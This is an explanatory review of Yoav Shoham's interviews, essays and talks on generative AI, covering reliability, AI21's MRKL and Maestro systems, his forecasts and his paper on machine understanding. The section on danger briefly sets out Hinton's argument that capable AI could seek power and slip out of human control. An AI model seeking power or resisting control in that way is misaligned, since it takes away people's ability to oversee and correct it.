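# Yoav Shoham's podcast appearances and press interviews on generative AI

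## Yoav Shoham, AI21 Labs and the record of his interviews

Yoav Shoham is an Israeli computer scientist, a professor emeritus at Stanford University and a co-founder of AI21 Labs, a Tel Aviv company that was building large language models before they were widely known. A large language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions and write. ChatGPT is the best-known product built on one. Since 2021 Shoham has repeatedly told newspapers, podcast hosts and conference audiences that these programs are brilliant but unreliable, and that a business can't depend on one until somebody builds a larger system around it. He thinks people overrate AI when they expect it to replace programmers or wipe out humanity.

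Shoham grew up in Haifa and studied computer science at the Technion somewhat reluctantly, because he had wanted to be an architect. He then went to Yale for a doctorate because he didn't want to work in the computing profession, he recalled in *Both the utopia and apocalypse scenarios ignore AI's limitations*, a spring 2026 interview with CTech, the English-language site of the Israeli business daily Calcalist. AI attracted him because it let him do philosophy on a computer scientist's pay. At Stanford, where he taught for nearly three decades, he worked on logic, AI and game theory. His colleagues there included John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence".

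He was also the founding chair of the AI Index, a yearly Stanford report on trends in the field. His biography in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI in the Enterprise* (2025) lists several of the main AI research prizes among his awards. In June 2023 he became head of the scientific advisory committee of Israel's national AI program. He also started and sold three companies. According to the notes to Walden Catalyst's *The Next Wave*, a podcast on which he was a guest, the software firm Ariba bought TradingDynamics, and Google bought Katango and Timeful.

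Shoham founded AI21 Labs, his fourth company, in 2017 with Amnon Shashua, a Hebrew University computer scientist who runs the driver-assistance company Mobileye, and Ori Goshen, an entrepreneur and veteran of the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit. Shoham met Goshen through Goshen's wife, Noga, with whom he ran a coding school for young adults from disadvantaged backgrounds. The founders expected that learning from text would give a machine much, but not all, of what it needs to handle language.

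### What a language model does, and why it makes things up

A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the slightly longer text. A few hundred rounds of this make an answer. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities at each step:

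P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ | prompt) = P(w₁ | prompt) × P(w₂ | prompt, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | prompt, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Here w₁ to wₙ are the tokens of the answer, and the vertical bar means "given". Each token has to fit the ones before it, so the answer can continue fluently from an early wrong token.

The probabilities come from training. Engineers run the model over enormous amounts of text and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, so that the word that came next gets a higher probability. In the Fortune newsletter *What an A.I. ‘Miracle’ says about the future of business technology*, Kahn and Vanian (2022) described the surprising finding that a large enough model, trained only to fill in words, can also translate, answer questions and write original passages.

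Nothing in the procedure checks whether a sentence is true. Training favors text that resembles the training text, and a false statement can resemble it as well as a true one. When a language model presents a false statement as fact, the error is called a hallucination. Kahn and Vanian's examples came from GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, before ChatGPT. GPT-3 correctly added two and two, but it would probably give a wrong answer with equal confidence if asked to add several four- and five-digit numbers. If asked for the current weather in New York, it would give the temperature from when its training data was collected. The weather error is easier to fix, since the model only needs access to a forecast.

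In *AI ‘prompt and pray’ hasn’t cut it in the enterprise*, a commentary for Fortune, Shoham (2025) argued that a model defines a probability distribution, so its answers to prompts are probabilistic and ridiculous errors are inherent. The last step is a bit quick, because a model that put 99.99% of its probability on the right answer would be just as probabilistic and quite dependable. The trouble lies more in training models to produce likely text, and in wrong answers being as fluent as right ones. If that is correct, engineers can reduce the error rate, and measurement is needed to show how far they have done so.

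In symbolic AI, the tradition Shoham met as a student, people instead write explicit rules and logic for the machine. Addition shows the difference. Shoham noted in *Language models that reason*, an essay from about the end of 2021, that GPT-3 and AI21's own model could add one- and two-digit numbers well but produced nonsense for 1,123 plus 5,813. A program that follows the schoolbook method (add the units, carry, move one column left) gets 6,936 and is right for numbers of any length, and its programmer can point to every step. But nobody has managed to write enough rules to cover ordinary language. Symbolic methods dominated the AI boom of the 1980s, Shoham told CTech, and disappointment followed in the 1990s, a slump known as the "AI winter". Statistical learning took over once there was enough data and computing power.

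The two approaches can work together. In April 2022 AI21 presented a system called MRKL, pronounced "miracle". Kahn and Vanian explained that a component called a router first classified each question. It sent arithmetic to an ordinary calculator, exchange rates to a currency converter and weather to a forecasting site. Shoham counted 55 such modules. If the router's classification was uncertain, the question went to AI21's language model, which also helped write the sentences around the answer. Shoham uses the term "AI system" for a combination like this, of a language model and the tools, checks and control software around it.

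### AI21's products

The company's first product was Wordtune, a browser extension that suggested other ways to phrase a sentence. It came out on October 27, 2020, and Kahn (2020) covered the launch that day in *Startup cofounded by A.I. heavy hitters debuts editing tool*. In August 2021, the company released Jurassic-1, a language model that outside developers could use in their own programs. Its largest version had 178 billion parameters, 3 billion more than GPT-3, according to VentureBeat's *AI21 Labs trains a massive language model to rival OpenAI's GPT-3*.

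OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. AI21 released its next model, Jurassic-2, on March 9, 2023, in three sizes and with five ready-made programming interfaces for businesses, as reported in CTech's *AI21 Labs looking to challenge OpenAI in language model race*.

A company profile by Contrary Research, which writes for investors, describes AI21's two most recent products. Jamba, from March 2024, is a family of models that combines the transformer, the design behind most language models, with a newer design called Mamba to process long documents with less memory. Maestro, from March 2025, is orchestration software, which plans a task, chooses which models and tools to call, and checks their results. It works with other companies' models as well as AI21's.

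The products Shoham had to sell changed over the years, from a writing aid to language models and then to software that supervises language models. This is useful context for his interviews.

### The interviews and what they can show

Few early interviews with Shoham are on record. VentureBeat interviewed him by email when Jurassic-1 came out, and its article is the fullest American press coverage of him from 2021. The Jerusalem Post's *Shashua's AI21 Labs launches breakthrough NLP model* quoted him once. Ray's ZDNet article, *Watch out, GPT-3, here comes AI21's 'Jurassic' language model*, relied on the press release and a technical paper Shoham co-wrote. KrASIA also interviewed him by email for *Israel’s AI21 Labs builds deep tech to reinvent how we read*, apparently from early 2021. That article opens with a notice that it was written with the help of Wordtune, the product it describes.

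Coverage of Shoham in the American business press comes almost entirely from Fortune, in Kahn's report on the Wordtune launch and the 2022 newsletter. CTech's *AI21 Labs*, an index of the site's stories about the company, lists no interview with him before August 2022. He was a guest on the podcast The Pulse of AI on November 7, 2022, about three weeks before ChatGPT's release. Only a handful of texts therefore record his views before ChatGPT, and the most useful for judging whether it changed his mind is the essay he wrote himself.

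The press pieces get longer over time. The first, CTech's *The future of generative AI will be in its precision*, published on December 29, 2022, was a few paragraphs from a conference. VentureBeat's *AI21 Labs co-founder says we usually win when competing with OpenAI* (September 2023), Globes' *Yoav Shoham* (March 2025) and the 2026 CTech interview are full question-and-answer interviews.

Newspaper interviews include only part of a conversation, and VentureBeat told readers that it had edited and condensed its interview with Shoham. The Globes and CTech interviews were probably also translated, since both outlets belong to Hebrew-language business papers and the photographs in the 2026 interview still have Hebrew captions. This affects tone more than substance. For example, Shoham often says that a system that is right 95% of the time is no use to a business. In VentureBeat, the company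 that relies on such a system is "dead in the water", while in CTech's 2026 interview the supplier "will not be trusted". Shoham or a translator may have softened the wording, and the English text doesn't show which. It is therefore safer to compare his claims across the years than his wording.

Reporters can push back or ask somebody else. Globes asked Shoham why Jamba was missing from the top of the public model rankings. In 2021 VentureBeat reported that AI21 had declined to comment on what it had done about bias in Jurassic-1. It also quoted Os Keyes, a University of Washington researcher with early access to the model, who called the model "fragile". Reports of Shoham's speeches offer less of this. CTech's *AI will become another employee*, about an October 2025 talk, is mostly quotations that the reporter chose.

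Podcasts give Shoham time to argue his views. His episode of Invested (2024), the podcast of the venture capital firm Aleph, ran for 69 minutes. On Eye on A.I. (2025), hosted by the former New York Times journalist Craig Smith, nearly eleven minutes are listed in the timestamps for the question of whether a machine can understand anything. Shoham had already devoted a seminar to that question, *Understanding Understanding* (2023), at Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI). Most of these conversations exist in writing only as show notes, which consist of a summary by the host and perhaps a list of topics with times. Readers can use these notes to establish that a subject came up, but not reliably how Shoham defended his view of it.

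Some hosts also had an interest in the guest. Walden Catalyst is an investor in AI21, as it discloses in the notes to its undated podcast. The software company Amdocs produced *Beyond experimentation* (2024), and one of its division presidents asked the questions. This Week in Startups' *Orchestrating Smarter AI Systems with AI21 Labs’ Yoav Shoham* (2025), a 22-minute episode, was made with Google Cloud. Its notes promote a Google Cloud report and Google's protocol for communication between agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over several steps. Google is also an investor in AI21. SiliconANGLE (2023) named it among the backers of a $155 million funding round that August. These ties made hard questions less likely, though they don't make what Shoham said false.

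The main appearances, with his two essays, are these:

| Date | Outlet | Kind of outlet | What can be read today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2021 | VentureBeat | US trade press, answers by email | Full text |
| About end of 2021 | Shoham, for DeepLearning.AI | His own essay | Full text |
| Apr 19, 2022 | Kahn and Vanian, in Fortune | US business press, newsletter | Full text |
| Nov 7, 2022 | The Pulse of AI | Podcast | Show notes |
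| Dec 29, 2022 | CTech | Israeli business press, conference interview | Short text, with video |
| May 10, 2023 | Stanford HAI | University seminar | Abstract, with recording |
| Sept 2023 | VentureBeat | US trade press | Full text, condensed |
| Jan 24, 2024 | Amdocs | Company podcast | Show notes, one quotation |
| Aug 14, 2024 | Invested | Venture capital firm's podcast | Show notes |
| Feb 10, 2025 | Shoham, in Fortune | His own commentary | Full text |
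| Feb 12, 2025 | Stanford Graduate School of Business | University webinar | Description, with recording |
| Mar 27, 2025 | Eye on A.I. | Journalist's podcast | Show notes, timestamps |
| Mar 30, 2025 | Globes | Israeli business press | Full text |
| July 10, 2025 | This Week in Startups | Podcast made with Google Cloud | Show notes, timestamps |
| Oct 21, 2025 | CTech | Israeli business press, report of a talk | Full text of the report |
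| Spring 2026 | CTech | Israeli business press | Full text |

Shoham had a product to sell in every one of these interviews, and at least once it shows. At the launch of Jurassic-1 in August 2021, he told VentureBeat that the model could solve simple arithmetic problems "like adding two large numbers". A few months later, he wrote in an essay that the same model produced nonsense when asked to add four-digit numbers. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and the second is more believable because it counted against his own company's product. For the same reason, his admissions deserve more trust than his assurances, such as his claim to Globes in 2025 that Jamba makes almost no errors.

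It is harder to tell how far commercial interest shapes his central claim, that a language model is not enough by itself. Since March 2025 the claim has also been the sales pitch for Maestro. Maestro can't be why he came to believe it, because he was already making the claim in 2021, when the company's big new product was a language model. But even then he presented AI21 as a company founded to supply what language models lack.

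## What he told newspapers about reliability, hype and danger before and after ChatGPT

Before ChatGPT existed, Shoham was already warning that language models often give bad answers, and his warning has barely changed since. But after ChatGPT he addressed different customers, proposed a different remedy and spoke more sharply about the rest of the industry.

### The warning before ChatGPT

On December 29, 2022, a month after ChatGPT's release, CTech published a short conference interview in which Shoham said that language models give confident answers which are sometimes amazingly accurate and often aren't. The reporter had just asked him whether Google should worry about ChatGPT, so the remark doesn't show that he was warning about reliability before the release. In an earlier interview, from August 4, 2022, his message was that most people would need to be literate in AI and should start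 trying it out, according to the summary in CTech's index.

The essay he wrote around the end of 2021 is much better evidence. Shoham argued that language models guess missing words surprisingly well but don't understand their guesses and can't explain them. He wrote that the guesses are often wrong and can then be "downright ridiculous". He also named finance, law and medicine as fields where nobody can use a system they don't trust. His 2025 and 2026 interviews add little about the basic fault. AI21 acted on this diagnosis with Jurassic-X, which it built on its MRKL design of April 2022. DeepLearning.AI's article *Neural Nets + Rules = Truer Text* presented Jurassic-X as an attempt to stop text generators from producing nonsense.

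In a guest essay for VentureBeat from about mid-December 2022, Shoham noted that in 2019 the columnist Tiernan Ray had already found flashes of brilliance mixed with gibberish in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Newer examples came from ChatGPT, which explained why 1,000 is greater than 1,062, couldn't tell if Abraham Lincoln's killer was on the same continent as Lincoln when he shot him, and ranked the abacus above modern processors for training neural networks. Without proper controls, Shoham wrote, such programs produce as much wrong content as useful content.

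That rate is far worse than the 5% of nonsense he began citing nine months later. The models may have improved, or he may have had different tasks in mind. He gave no measurement for either figure.

### A different customer, remedy and tone

In December 2022 Shoham was still talking mainly to people who write. As examples of writing that has to be right, he gave an email to a customer and a letter to a boss or a loved one. The worst harm he reported was a publisher's complaint that fixing a program's nonsense took as much time as the program had saved. He proposed tying the output to sources that readers can trace and giving the models better reasoning. Above all he wanted what he called "product-algo fit", meaning a product manager who knows what the model does badly and divides the work between user and machine accordingly. This advice suited his company, whose best-known product was Wordtune.

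By September 2023 AI21 was targeting large companies. Shoham told VentureBeat that AI21 had seen itself as primarily an enterprise business from the start and had launched Wordtune because companies weren't ready to buy. In 2026 he told CTech that AI21 had "shifted" to enterprise customers because competing for consumers takes enormous investment. These accounts don't fit together well. The earlier one has some support, since AI21 was offering Jurassic-1 to outside developers in 2021. But the later one fits better with the four changes in business focus that Gilad (2026) counted in *We went through five stages of grief in an hour*, a Hebrew interview with Shoham and Goshen for Globes.

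His position on chatbots also changed. In 2023 he admitted to VentureBeat that AI21 may have lost a few deals because OpenAI was ahead in chat, and he promised a product like ChatGPT. In March 2025 he told Globes that AI21 had not invested in a chatbot for the general public and that he didn't know whether this had been a mistake.

Shoham's proposed remedy shifted over time from changing the model itself to adding software around it. In the 2021 essay, the "holy grail" was to build symbolic reasoning into the neural network's own operation. In September 2023 he was selling smaller models built for single tasks, which he called Lego pieces. By 2025 he was recommending orchestration software around the model. MRKL already worked partly this way, so only his emphasis had changed, and in 2026 he still expected statistical and symbolic methods to merge eventually.

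Shoham's tone toward competitors became more critical. In 2021 he listed OpenAI's and Microsoft's models next to his own and called the excitement about them justified. In the December 2022 essay he used a picture of a donkey on the moon reading Tolstoy to explain what image generators do well. Many pictures fit that request, so the program can easily produce one. In the Globes interview he used the donkey to mock richer competitors. He said AI21 had little interest in a model that could draw one, or in throwing all available data at a mass of processors and launching a crowd-pleasing chatbot along the way.

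Some of this sharpness comes from interviewers' questions about competitors, which he doesn't face when writing an essay. VentureBeat spoke to him in the week OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for companies, and Globes asked why AI21 had raised so much less money than its rivals. He also gave the competition some credit in 2026, when he told CTech that a whole system behind ChatGPT decides which model or tool to use. That is fair, but it weakens his contrast between a bare model and a proper AI system, since the best-known chatbot now counts as a system.

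### Right 95% of the time

Shoham's most repeated argument is that a company can't accept a program that is brilliant 95% of the time and talks nonsense the other 5%. The earliest known version is in VentureBeat's 2023 interview with him. The percentages are illustrative, and the argument depends on how serious the consequences of an error are.

Suppose a right answer is worth *b* to a business and a wrong answer that nobody catches costs it *c*. At 95% accuracy the average answer is worth

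0.95*b* − 0.05*c*,

which is positive as long as *c* is less than 19 times *b*. A clumsy product description costs the shop about as much as a good one earns, so the shop comes out well ahead. A wrong operation can cost thousands of times what a right answer saves. Shoham made the same point with people in an October 2025 talk that CTech reported: errors 5% of the time are acceptable in a student and catastrophic in a doctor. His flat statement to Globes that a business with this error rate is "dead" therefore goes too far. In 2026 he allowed that AI already helps a great deal with brainstorming and handles much routine work effectively.

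He has two better reasons for treating a 5% error rate as worse than it sounds. One is that the errors are hard to find. He told Globes that they are hidden in long, fluent text, and in 2026 he added that readers notice them mainly in subjects they know well. If an employee has to check 20 answers to find the bad one, the company pays for all 20 checks. The publisher in the 2022 essay had this problem.

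The other reason, which he mentioned only briefly in the October 2025 talk, is that errors accumulate when a task has several steps. If each step is right 95% of the time, errors are independent, and any error spoils the result, a ten-step task succeeds 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰) and a twenty-step task 36% of the time. This also shows why he emphasizes checking so heavily. A check that catches and repairs nine errors in ten raises each step's accuracy to 99.5%, and the twenty-step task then succeeds about 90% of the time.

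Shoham doesn't compare AI's mistakes with the ones people make in financial reports and operating rooms, though he partly addresses the comparison by saying that a model's errors differ in size. In 2026 he told CTech that AI systems resemble a brilliant employee who can also destroy the company with a wave of the hand. If he is right, the worst errors matter more than the average error rate, so 95% is the wrong number to quote.

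### Why so few projects launch

Shoham's main evidence that unreliability holds companies back is a figure he attributes to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. He told Globes that companies test hundreds of AI projects and launch only 6% of them, and he gave the same figure for projects reaching production in his Fortune commentary a month earlier. His co-founder Goshen described the figure differently at a conference in September 2024, saying, according to CTech, that 6% of *organizations* had adopted generative AI in production.

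The difference is large, so at least one of the founders had the figure wrong. If 100 companies each run 20 projects, and six of the companies put one project into production, then 6% of the companies have launched something, but only 0.3% of the projects have been launched.

The cause is even less certain than the number. In May 2024 The Jerusalem Post (2024) reported a talk in which Shoham attributed the scarcity of deployments to people not yet knowing enough about AI or understanding how it could reduce their costs. By March 2025 he was giving inaccuracy as the main reason. In October 2025 he cited an MIT study, according to which 95% of AI projects fail, and blamed both unreliable models and a lack of good product managers. All these causes may well contribute, but a low launch rate doesn't show which of them is responsible, and companies also abandon projects for reasons unrelated to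 AI.

### Correct answers and predictions

In the 2026 interview, which CTech published in English on April 13, Shoham tried to say more precisely where language models are safe to use. The Hebrew original probably ran on April 9, because the interview mentions a news report from that morning which CTech covered on that date. He said that some questions have no objective truth to find, so statistical prediction is all anyone can do. He gave weather forecasting as an example and thought it was reasonable to use AI for it. Relying on the system becomes a problem, he said, when a correct answer exists and the system may well miss it.

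His own examples don't support this distinction very well. Shoham, who sculpts as a hobby, once asked ChatGPT and Google's Gemini whether a stone he was working with was natural. Both gave plausible arguments based on its shape, its fine lines and its supposed name, and he used the case to show how convincing a wrong argument can be. The question has a correct answer, yet he was relaxed about the error, because mistaking one stone for another does a sculptor little harm. He contrasted it with surgery based on wrong information and a decision based on a faulty summary of a financial report. But deciding whether to operate is partly a prediction about how a patient will do with and without the operation, and the cases differ instead in how much harm a mistake would do.

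AI can be easier to trust on questions that have a correct answer, because software can often check it. A calculator can check a sum, and a program can compare a figure in a summary with the figure in the report. Shoham used this reasoning in Fortune, where he wrote that models trained to reason at length do best in fields such as mathematics, because there is a clear way to verify the result. The hard cases for a business are those where a mistake is expensive and nobody can check the answer quickly.

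### Hype, jobs and cost

Shoham thinks AI is overhyped for the next few years and possibly underhyped for the next decade. He told CTech in 2026 that for some years investment would probably stay ahead of what the technology can deliver, but that a company that wants a place in the AI era in 10 or 20 years has to invest now. He fears that overpromising will lead to an equally exaggerated correction, and he called the market "manic-depressive". His view is sensible and very hard to refute, because it is consistent with both a crash in the next few years and a boom later.

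His remarks about companies that boast of AI have changed more than the facts have. In January 2024, according to CTech's *AI21 CEO*, he said every chief executive of a large or medium-sized company wanted to put AI first, which he took as a sign of growth. He also predicted "a kind of funding bubble" for AI, meaning that money would keep coming. In 2026 he challenged his interviewer to name one company that doesn't call itself an AI company. He now called this AI-washing, a term he uses both for overstating how much AI a company uses and for blaming layoffs on AI.

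Shoham is skeptical of sweeping claims about AI's effect on jobs. He accepts that some companies are laying off developers and that AI does some tasks faster and more cheaply. But he said that companies that hired too many people are using AI as an opportunity to cut staff, and that IBM was hiring aggressively after laying off thousands. One company is weak evidence about the labor market, and he gave no figures. He expects the tasks within a job to change more than the number of jobs. For example, he thinks law firms will have to charge for the value of their work instead of by the hour, because AI breaks the link between hours worked and results.

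He is equally doubtful that "software as a service is dead". Investors were selling shares in companies that rent out software over the internet because they feared AI would make those companies redundant. CTech's interviewer brought up Wix, an Israeli website builder that had lost two-thirds of its market value since the start of 2025. Shoham said he didn't know Wix's business in detail but considered the general claim inaccurate.

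Cost doesn't come up in the 2021 essay, but by 2023 Shoham was telling VentureBeat that models are expensive to run. Ordinary software costs very little per use, whereas every call to a language model occupies costly hardware. In 2026 he compared a call to waking "a big, hungry beast". In Fortune the year before, he had said that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 sometimes worked on a question for 30 minutes, which cost several dollars. By his estimate, the Chinese model R1 cost about a tenth as much, so the price of an answer can fall quickly. Even at R1's price, he argued, companies couldn't afford to run such models on a large scale without control and oversight.

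### His forecasts

For somebody who warns about hype, Shoham has been rather optimistic about the near future.

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| End of 2021, Shoham's essay: 2022 may prove pivotal for joining symbolic reasoning to neural networks. | AI21 presented MRKL in April 2022, but ChatGPT, which runs on a neural language model, dominated the year. |
| December 2022, essay in VentureBeat: the shortcomings of generative AI will shrink dramatically, and soon. | His own rough error figures fell from about half to 5%, but in 2026 he still called reliability and accuracy the main barriers. |
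| September 2023, VentureBeat: in two years people will talk about AI systems instead of language models. | Mostly right. By 2025 he and much of the industry were talking about agents. |
| January 2024, CTech: "ChatGPT5" will come out this year, and companies will launch more AI products for customers. | OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The forecast about products gave no number. |
| February 2025, Shoham in Fortune: companies will move to mass deployment in 2025. | In October 2025 he said mass adoption wouldn't happen overnight and a large gap remained. |
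| April 2026, CTech: the gap between investment and successful launches will narrow, and within two or three years it may be clear what works. | Too early to judge. |

Shoham's predictions were most accurate about the direction of the technology and least accurate about how soon businesses would trust it. His forecast of mass deployment was the most clearly wrong, and his own later statements are enough to show it. He made that forecast a month before AI21 launched Maestro, in an article arguing that AI systems were the missing piece.

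### Danger

Shoham hardly wrote or spoke about the danger of AI in 2021 and 2022, so there is no earlier position to compare with his later one. Reporters started asking him about it afterwards. In March 2025, Globes asked him about Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google in 2023 to warn about AI. Shoham, who knows Hinton personally, said he respected him but disagreed. He said that whether machines can compete with human intelligence is an open question, but that it is a stretch to go from there to "death notices for the human race".

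In interviews after leaving Google, Hinton argued that AI models may learn in a better way than the brain does, because the largest models of the time held far more knowledge than any one person with perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a human brain. Copies of a model can also instantly share what each has learned, which people can't do. Hinton thought such systems might overtake people within 5 to 20 years. More control helps a system pursue almost any goal, and there are very few examples of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. Even if most developers are careful, some people will want to use these systems to win wars or manipulate voters.

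Shoham answers the first part of this by saying that nobody knows whether machines will match people, and that artificial neural networks work far more simply than the brain. He made the point about simplicity in reply to another executive's claim that silicon can do anything a brain can. It has some force against that claim but much less against Hinton, because Hinton starts from the same fact and finds it alarming that such a simple network can learn so much.

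He doesn't say why a machine more capable than people would stay under their control, or why it wouldn't seek power on the way to some other goal. He guesses that machines will increasingly empower people over the next 20 years, and that in 200 years the question will be where the boundary between human and machine lies. But if no one knows how capable machines will become, his 20-year forecast is uncertain too. In 2026 he told CTech that predictions of both utopia and apocalypse assume AI has unlimited potential, but Hinton's argument assumes only machines that are better than people at getting what they aim for. In fairness, Shoham was answering a few questions in a newspaper interview, and Globes didn't press him on control.

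He told Globes that his biggest concern was that AI is "too dumb". He said it does amazing things but produces absolute nonsense when it goes wrong. This applies his reliability argument to society, and the danger is real, since people can do harm by trusting a bad answer. But the argument weakens as the models improve, while Hinton's concern becomes more serious.

The two things he said worry him most about society come from AI that does its job well. AI can imitate people's voices and faces, so he can no longer trust that a familiar face on television is real, and he said this keeps him up at night. He also fears for the shared information that liberal democracy depends on. People already receive too much information, he said, some of it honestly mistaken and a growing part of it dishonest, and it is getting harder to know what is true. Hinton gave a very similar warning in 2023.

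## What he argued in podcasts and talks about understanding, orchestration and agents

Newspaper reporters mostly asked Shoham how AI would affect business and society. Podcast hosts also let him discuss the question that drew him into the field, whether a machine can understand anything. Before ChatGPT, the notes to The Pulse of AI listed philosophy and ethics alongside AI21's language products. The notes to Invisible Machines' hour-long episode *Yoav Shoham, Stanford Professor, AI21 Labs Co-Founder* (October 2023) mention how life and work might change as people become more intertwined with AI. The title of his Invested episode lists what machines understand about people, leading AI in Israel and at Stanford, AI21's innovations, and what people get wrong about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people on most intellectual tasks.

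According to the notes to the January 2024 Amdocs podcast, Shoham doesn't believe that generative AI truly exists, even though he sells it. The notes don't include his reason. He also thinks trust is impossible if, as the notes quote him, "you don't know what you're going to get". He is asking for predictability, which is different from accuracy. If two programs make the same number of mistakes, a company can work around the one that gets every date before 1900 wrong, but not the one whose mistakes are random.

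His arguments are much easier to follow in the research papers he wrote with colleagues on the same subjects.

### When a machine understands something

In May 2023 Shoham gave a seminar on understanding at Stanford. Stanford HAI's abstract names Ada Lovelace and the philosopher John Searle as people who thought machines can't really understand, and puts Shoham "with Turing". In 1950 Alan Turing proposed judging a machine's intelligence by whether a questioner can tell its answers from a person's. Searle replied decades later by imagining a man in a room who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese messages by following written rules. Searle argued that the man doesn't understand the messages, so a computer that follows rules doesn't either.

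The seminar grew into a paper, *Understanding Understanding* (2024), which Shoham wrote with Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia who also worked at AI21. The two sympathize with the skeptics' intuitions but find their arguments vague. For example, skeptics who say a machine lacks "semantics" leave unclear whether linking its words to a database of facts would help. Shoham and Leyton-Brown prefer to look only at how well a machine answers questions, because they think a concept means nothing beyond its practical consequences.

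Their definition always concerns a particular subject, such as arithmetic or the Second World War. An examiner draws questions from the subject at random and gives each answer a score *S* between 0 and 1, where 0 means the answer is ridiculous. The machine understands the subject if

average of *S* ≥ *PG* and probability that *S* = 0 ≤ *RID*.

*PG* is a passing grade, for example 0.7, and *RID* is the highest acceptable rate of ridiculous answers, for example 0.001. "I don't know" also counts as an answer. It scores close to perfect for a famous unsolved problem but is perhaps ridiculous for 1 + 1. A machine can therefore pass despite many ordinary mistakes, but one that is brilliant 95% of the time and gives ridiculous answers the other 5% fails, because 5% is 50 times the 0.001 limit.

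Ruling out rare nonsense takes a large sample. Suppose the limit is about one ridiculous answer in 2,000. A machine exactly at that limit has a 95% chance of getting through 100 questions without one and a 60% chance of getting through 1,000, so a clean run of 1,000 shows little. Its chance of getting through 10,000 is only 0.6%. At $10 for each human judgment, a test of 10,000 questions costs $100,000, and developers would have to repeat it whenever they retrained the model. Shoham told Globes that Jamba makes almost no errors but cited no graded answers. By this standard, he would need thousands of them to support the claim.

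Leyton-Brown and Shoham propose shortening the test by asking the machine for explanations. They define an explanation as a definite procedure that works for many questions, such as a piece of code, an equation or a lookup in a company's list of employees. If half the questions are about multiplication and half about literature, and the machine supplies a correct procedure for multiplying, the examiner can skip the multiplication questions. Each literature question then counts as much as four questions from the mixed test toward the average score, and about as much as two toward the rate of ridiculous answers.

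This works only if the machine always uses the procedure it states. The paper includes a counterexample from November 2023. Event B happens during A, and C starts after A starts and ends before B ends. These facts don't settle whether B or C starts first. ChatGPT correctly stated that A started first, then gave the order as B, C, A. After a hint that events have duration, it changed the order to A, C, B, with an equally confident explanation.

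Researchers have since looked for models that define a concept correctly but can't recognize or give an example of it. How common this is depends partly on the scoring. According to *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a critical post about one such study, the study's formula doubles the error rate. Even so, a correct definition is weaker evidence of understanding than a procedure that an examiner can run.

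In his 2026 interview with CTech, Shoham named compactness as another mark of understanding and used multiplication as his example. He gave no figures, so the ones here are illustrative. A machine that memorized the product of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999 would need a table with 1,000,000 entries. The school method needs only the 100 products of single digits, plus rules for carrying and lining up columns. To multiply 347 by 26, a pupil works out 347 × 6 = 2,082 and 347 × 20 = 6,940, then adds them to get 9,022. For numbers up to 999,999, the table would need a trillion entries, but the method would stay the same.

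Shoham also told CTech that a model which gives correct answers but also produces nonsense doesn't truly understand. This is consistent with his siding with Turing, since he still judges the machine by its answers. He doesn't rule out that machines will understand one day, and the 2024 paper ends with Turing's belief that "no such bounds can be set" on what machines can imitate. Its finding that language models pass only in narrow subjects, such as capital cities, applies to the models of that time, and newer ones would need to be tested again.

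His remarks about explanation and compactness fit the paper's definition of understanding less well. In the paper, an explanation reduces the number of questions an examiner needs to ask but isn't part of the definition, and looking inside the machine adds nothing. A million-entry table would therefore count as understanding three-digit multiplication. But in 2026 he objected that language models make up explanations afterwards that don't reflect how they reached the answer, which is a claim about what happens inside them. He could reasonably reply that no table is big enough for a subject like law, so any machine that passes a test in law must have found something more compact. That would make compactness a consequence of passing the test rather than an extra requirement.

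Keyon Vafa, a Harvard researcher, judges whether AI understands by a standard that Shoham's paper rejects. In the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025), Vafa looks for a reliable "world model", a stable framework that lets a machine reason in unfamiliar conditions. A language model can work out how to stack a marble, a beach ball and a stove pot on grass, a question it has presumably never seen. But Vafa argues that these apparent world models often fail under closer inspection. Leyton-Brown and Shoham see no reason to require a world model if the answers are good enough. In practice the disagreement may be small, since Vafa also expects the machine to demonstrate its world model reliably.

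### From MRKL to Maestro

AI21 had tried to back answers with accepted procedures two years before the paper on understanding. *MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022), which Shoham and Leyton-Brown co-wrote, describes a design that sends each question to a language model or to a tool such as a calculator. One advantage the paper lists is that the tool supplies a reason for the answer, for example that a sum is right because a calculator did it.

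The difficulty is giving the calculator the right problem. Only a language model can read "I dropped one ball" as a subtraction. Karpas and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter version of Jurassic-1 to pick out the numbers and the operation. After training only on single-digit numbers, the system answered additions of up to nine digits without error. GPT-3, which had no calculator, got 80% of three-digit additions right, 26% of four-digit ones and 9% of five-digit ones.

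Changes in wording caused many more errors. When the researchers trained the system on numerals and tested it on numbers written as words, such as "twenty seven plus thirteen", accuracy fell to 16%. Training on words carried over well to numerals. After training on one question phrasing, the system solved an average of 73% of division problems that weren't phrased as questions, with large differences between runs. Since the calculator did every calculation, all these errors came from misreading the problem. A tool can make the arithmetic reliable, but the system still depends on a language model to understand what the user wants.

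Maestro extends the idea from choosing a tool to planning and checking a whole task. Before its launch, companies often wrote their own software to check a model's answers, and SiliconANGLE (2025) noted that this software was hard to build and maintain. AI21 designed Maestro to reduce that work and to replace what Shoham calls "prompt and pray", in which a company gives a model an instruction and hopes for the best.

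Suppose a customer has bought three kettles for €120 and wants to return one, and the shop keeps 10% of the price. An orchestration system could handle this as follows:

1. A language model splits the request into steps: find the order, find the return rules, calculate the refund and write the reply.
2. The controller sends each step to a suitable tool. A database supplies the order, a language model finds the 10% fee in the rules, and a calculator works out 40 × 0.9 = 36.
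3. The controller checks the results. For example, it confirms that the fee appears in the rules and that the reply promises €36.
4. If a check fails, the controller repeats the step with information about the error. After several failures it passes the case to a person.

### Errors over many steps

Checking matters because errors accumulate: at 95% accuracy per step, ten independent steps all succeed only about 60% of the time.

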